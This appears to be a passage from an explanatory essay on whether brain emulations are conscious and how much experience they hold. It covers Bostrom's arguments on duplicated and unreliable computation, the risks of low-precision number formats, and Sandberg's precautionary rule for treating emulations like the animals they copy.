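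This matters for computers that guard against hardware faults by doing each calculation twice. If the machine compares the results after every operation and continues with a single answer, Bostrom's reasoning implies one experience, because neither copy of the calculation does enough on its own to support a mind before the two rejoin. If the machine compared them only once an hour, there would be two streams of experience for most of the hour. Checking less often could therefore double the amount of pain or pleasure in the machine.

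### Computers that make mistakes

Bostrom also considers computers that make random mistakes. An AND gate is a component that should output 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose each gate has a built-in 99% chance of giving the right output. A calculation with 1,000 gate operations would be error-free about once in 23,000 tries. Bostrom asks what happens if a computer like this runs a conscious program and, by extraordinary luck, every gate operation gives the right output.

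The experience occurs if the gates are perfectly reliable, but Bostrom holds that no program is running if their outputs are pure chance, even if those outputs happen to match a program's. Reliability can vary smoothly between these extremes, and he finds it implausible that experience would vanish at some exact percentage. He concludes that the amount of experience also varies smoothly, so a computer might contain 0.85 of a mind. Reducing the amount would not change how the experience feels. If a pain fell from 1 unit to 0.3, there would be less pain in the same sense as when one of two people with identical pains recovers.

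If Bostrom is right that experience can shrink in quantity without becoming less vivid, an operator could take away most of someone's experience without the person noticing. This would also weaken Chalmers's argument about replacing a person's neurons with chips one at a time. Chalmers thinks it absurd that her experience could fade while she kept insisting it was as vivid as before. On Bostrom's account, she could be right about the vividness while the quantity shrank, so she would not be overlooking anything.

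One objection is that every gate in the lucky run did exactly what a reliable gate would have done, and it is strange for an experience to depend on mistakes that never happened. Kanai and Ma answer that a system implements a computation only if it would also respond correctly to other inputs, since otherwise a clever observer could read almost any computation into a recording of almost anything. Their answer supports the claim that reliability matters, but it does not show that experience comes in fractions. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that a case can be indeterminate without being intermediate. There may be no fact about whether the lucky computer contains a mind, in which case a fraction such as 0.85 would not describe its experience.

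Synapses in the brain often fail to release transmitter, which raises a further problem. If unreliable parts reduce the quantity of experience, everyone may have less than one full mind, and an emulation without noise might have more experience than the original person. The best reply is that these failures are part of the brain's computation. A synapse that should release transmitter 20% of the time, and does, is working correctly. So whether a component counts as unreliable depends on which computation it is supposed to carry out.

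This reply also shows why ordinary rounding would not produce fractions of a mind. A processor that rounds always gives the same output for the same input, so it reliably carries out a slightly different computation. Rounding could change what the emulation experiences, or whether it experiences anything, but Bostrom's argument gives no reason to think it would reduce the amount of experience. Random hardware faults could reduce it, but they are so rare in working computers that the loss would be tiny.

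### A 5% chance of no experience

Suppose that a cheaper number format has a 5% chance of abolishing an emulation's experience while leaving its behaviour unchanged. Assume for simplicity that the precise format certainly preserves experience, and that the cheaper one costs 20% less to run, so that the same money buys 25% more time. The results differ for a person who hopes to survive as an emulation and an experimenter whose study involves pain:

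| | Precise format | Cheaper format |
|---|---|---|
| Survivor with a fixed budget: expected years of experience | 40 | 47.5 |
| Experimenter running the same study: expected hours of felt pain | 1,000 | 950 |
| Experimenter spending the same budget: expected hours of felt pain | 1,000 | 1,187.5 |

If only expected years matter, the person hoping to survive should choose the cheaper format as long as the chance of losing all experience is below 20%. Many people would still refuse to accept a 5% chance of dying on the first day in exchange for extra years at the end. They could not change their minds later, because an emulation without experience would still say it was glad to have survived.

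The 5% is uncertainty about the format itself, which preserves experience either in everyone of this kind or in no one. If a million people used it, there would be a 5% chance that all of them had died, whereas an operation that kills one patient in 20 would almost certainly kill about 50,000 of them. Making 20 copies of oneself in the same format would therefore give no protection, but keeping one copy in the precise format would.

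A 5% chance that the simulation is not conscious gives the experimenter almost no excuse. It reduces the expected pain by only 5%, and if the computing time saved by low-precision arithmetic goes to more runs, the expected pain rises. An experimenter who wanted to avoid causing pain would need a number format that was very likely to abolish experience, and could not check whether it had. Low-precision arithmetic could also alter experience without abolishing it, for instance by keeping pain circuits active after the stimulus had stopped, and this possibility should worry the experimenter more than the 5% chance does.

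So the survivor's worst mistake is to believe that an unconscious emulation is conscious, while the experimenter's is to believe that a conscious one is not. The same evidence can be strong enough to justify treating an emulation as though it feels pain, but too weak to justify staking one's life on its being conscious.

The survivor also has bigger reasons for doubt than the number format. *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* discusses a philosophy paper which argues that emulation cannot make people immortal if emulations are not conscious, and that nobody knows much about which things are conscious. If someone thinks a perfect digital emulation has only a 60% chance of being conscious, the lower-precision format reduces this to 57%. Bostrom and Shulman are more confident, holding that sufficiently accurate human emulations would be conscious and that becoming one can count as survival, much like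 waking from a coma.

### How much precision does caution require?

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes that when in this kind of doubt, we should take the precaution of acting as though every emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). Under this rule, an emulated mouse would get the same protection as a laboratory mouse.

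Taken literally, the rule applies to any emulation, however crude its arithmetic. This is sensible, because otherwise an experimenter could escape every obligation to an emulation by reducing its precision until somebody doubted that it was conscious. The rule is also easy to apply to a last-digit error, which gives no reason to treat the emulation any differently.

Treating an emulation like the original animal also means not damaging it carelessly, which sets a standard for the arithmetic. Trying a new number format on a running emulation is like giving a mouse an untested drug. The operator should first save the emulation's state and test the format on small circuits that nobody suspects of being conscious, then watch for signs of distress or seizures when the whole emulation switches to it. The precision should be high enough that random errors are well below the brain's own noise and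 systematic errors do not noticeably change its activity over long runs.

Beyond that point, more digits would protect the emulation only if experience depended on differences that never affect what the brain does. Someone who worries about such differences at the tenth decimal place has as much reason to worry about the twentieth, so caution gives no reason to stop at any particular precision. If experience needs truly continuous quantities, no number of digits would be enough. The money spent on extra precision would also do more for the emulation's welfare if it went to monitoring, backups or a longer life.

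The rule becomes expensive when an emulation is already damaged. If doctors may not end the life of a person with an incurable illness, Sandberg reasons, operators may not delete an emulation in the same condition. They could end up with many emulated "patients" who need costly computers and have no realistic chance of a cure. Numerical damage should often be easier to treat, because an operator can return to a state saved before the fault and continue with better arithmetic. If nobody saved such a state, the operator could pause the emulation until someone found a repair. Pausing would stop any suffering without destroying the patient, but the patient would then depend on someone remembering to restart the emulation.
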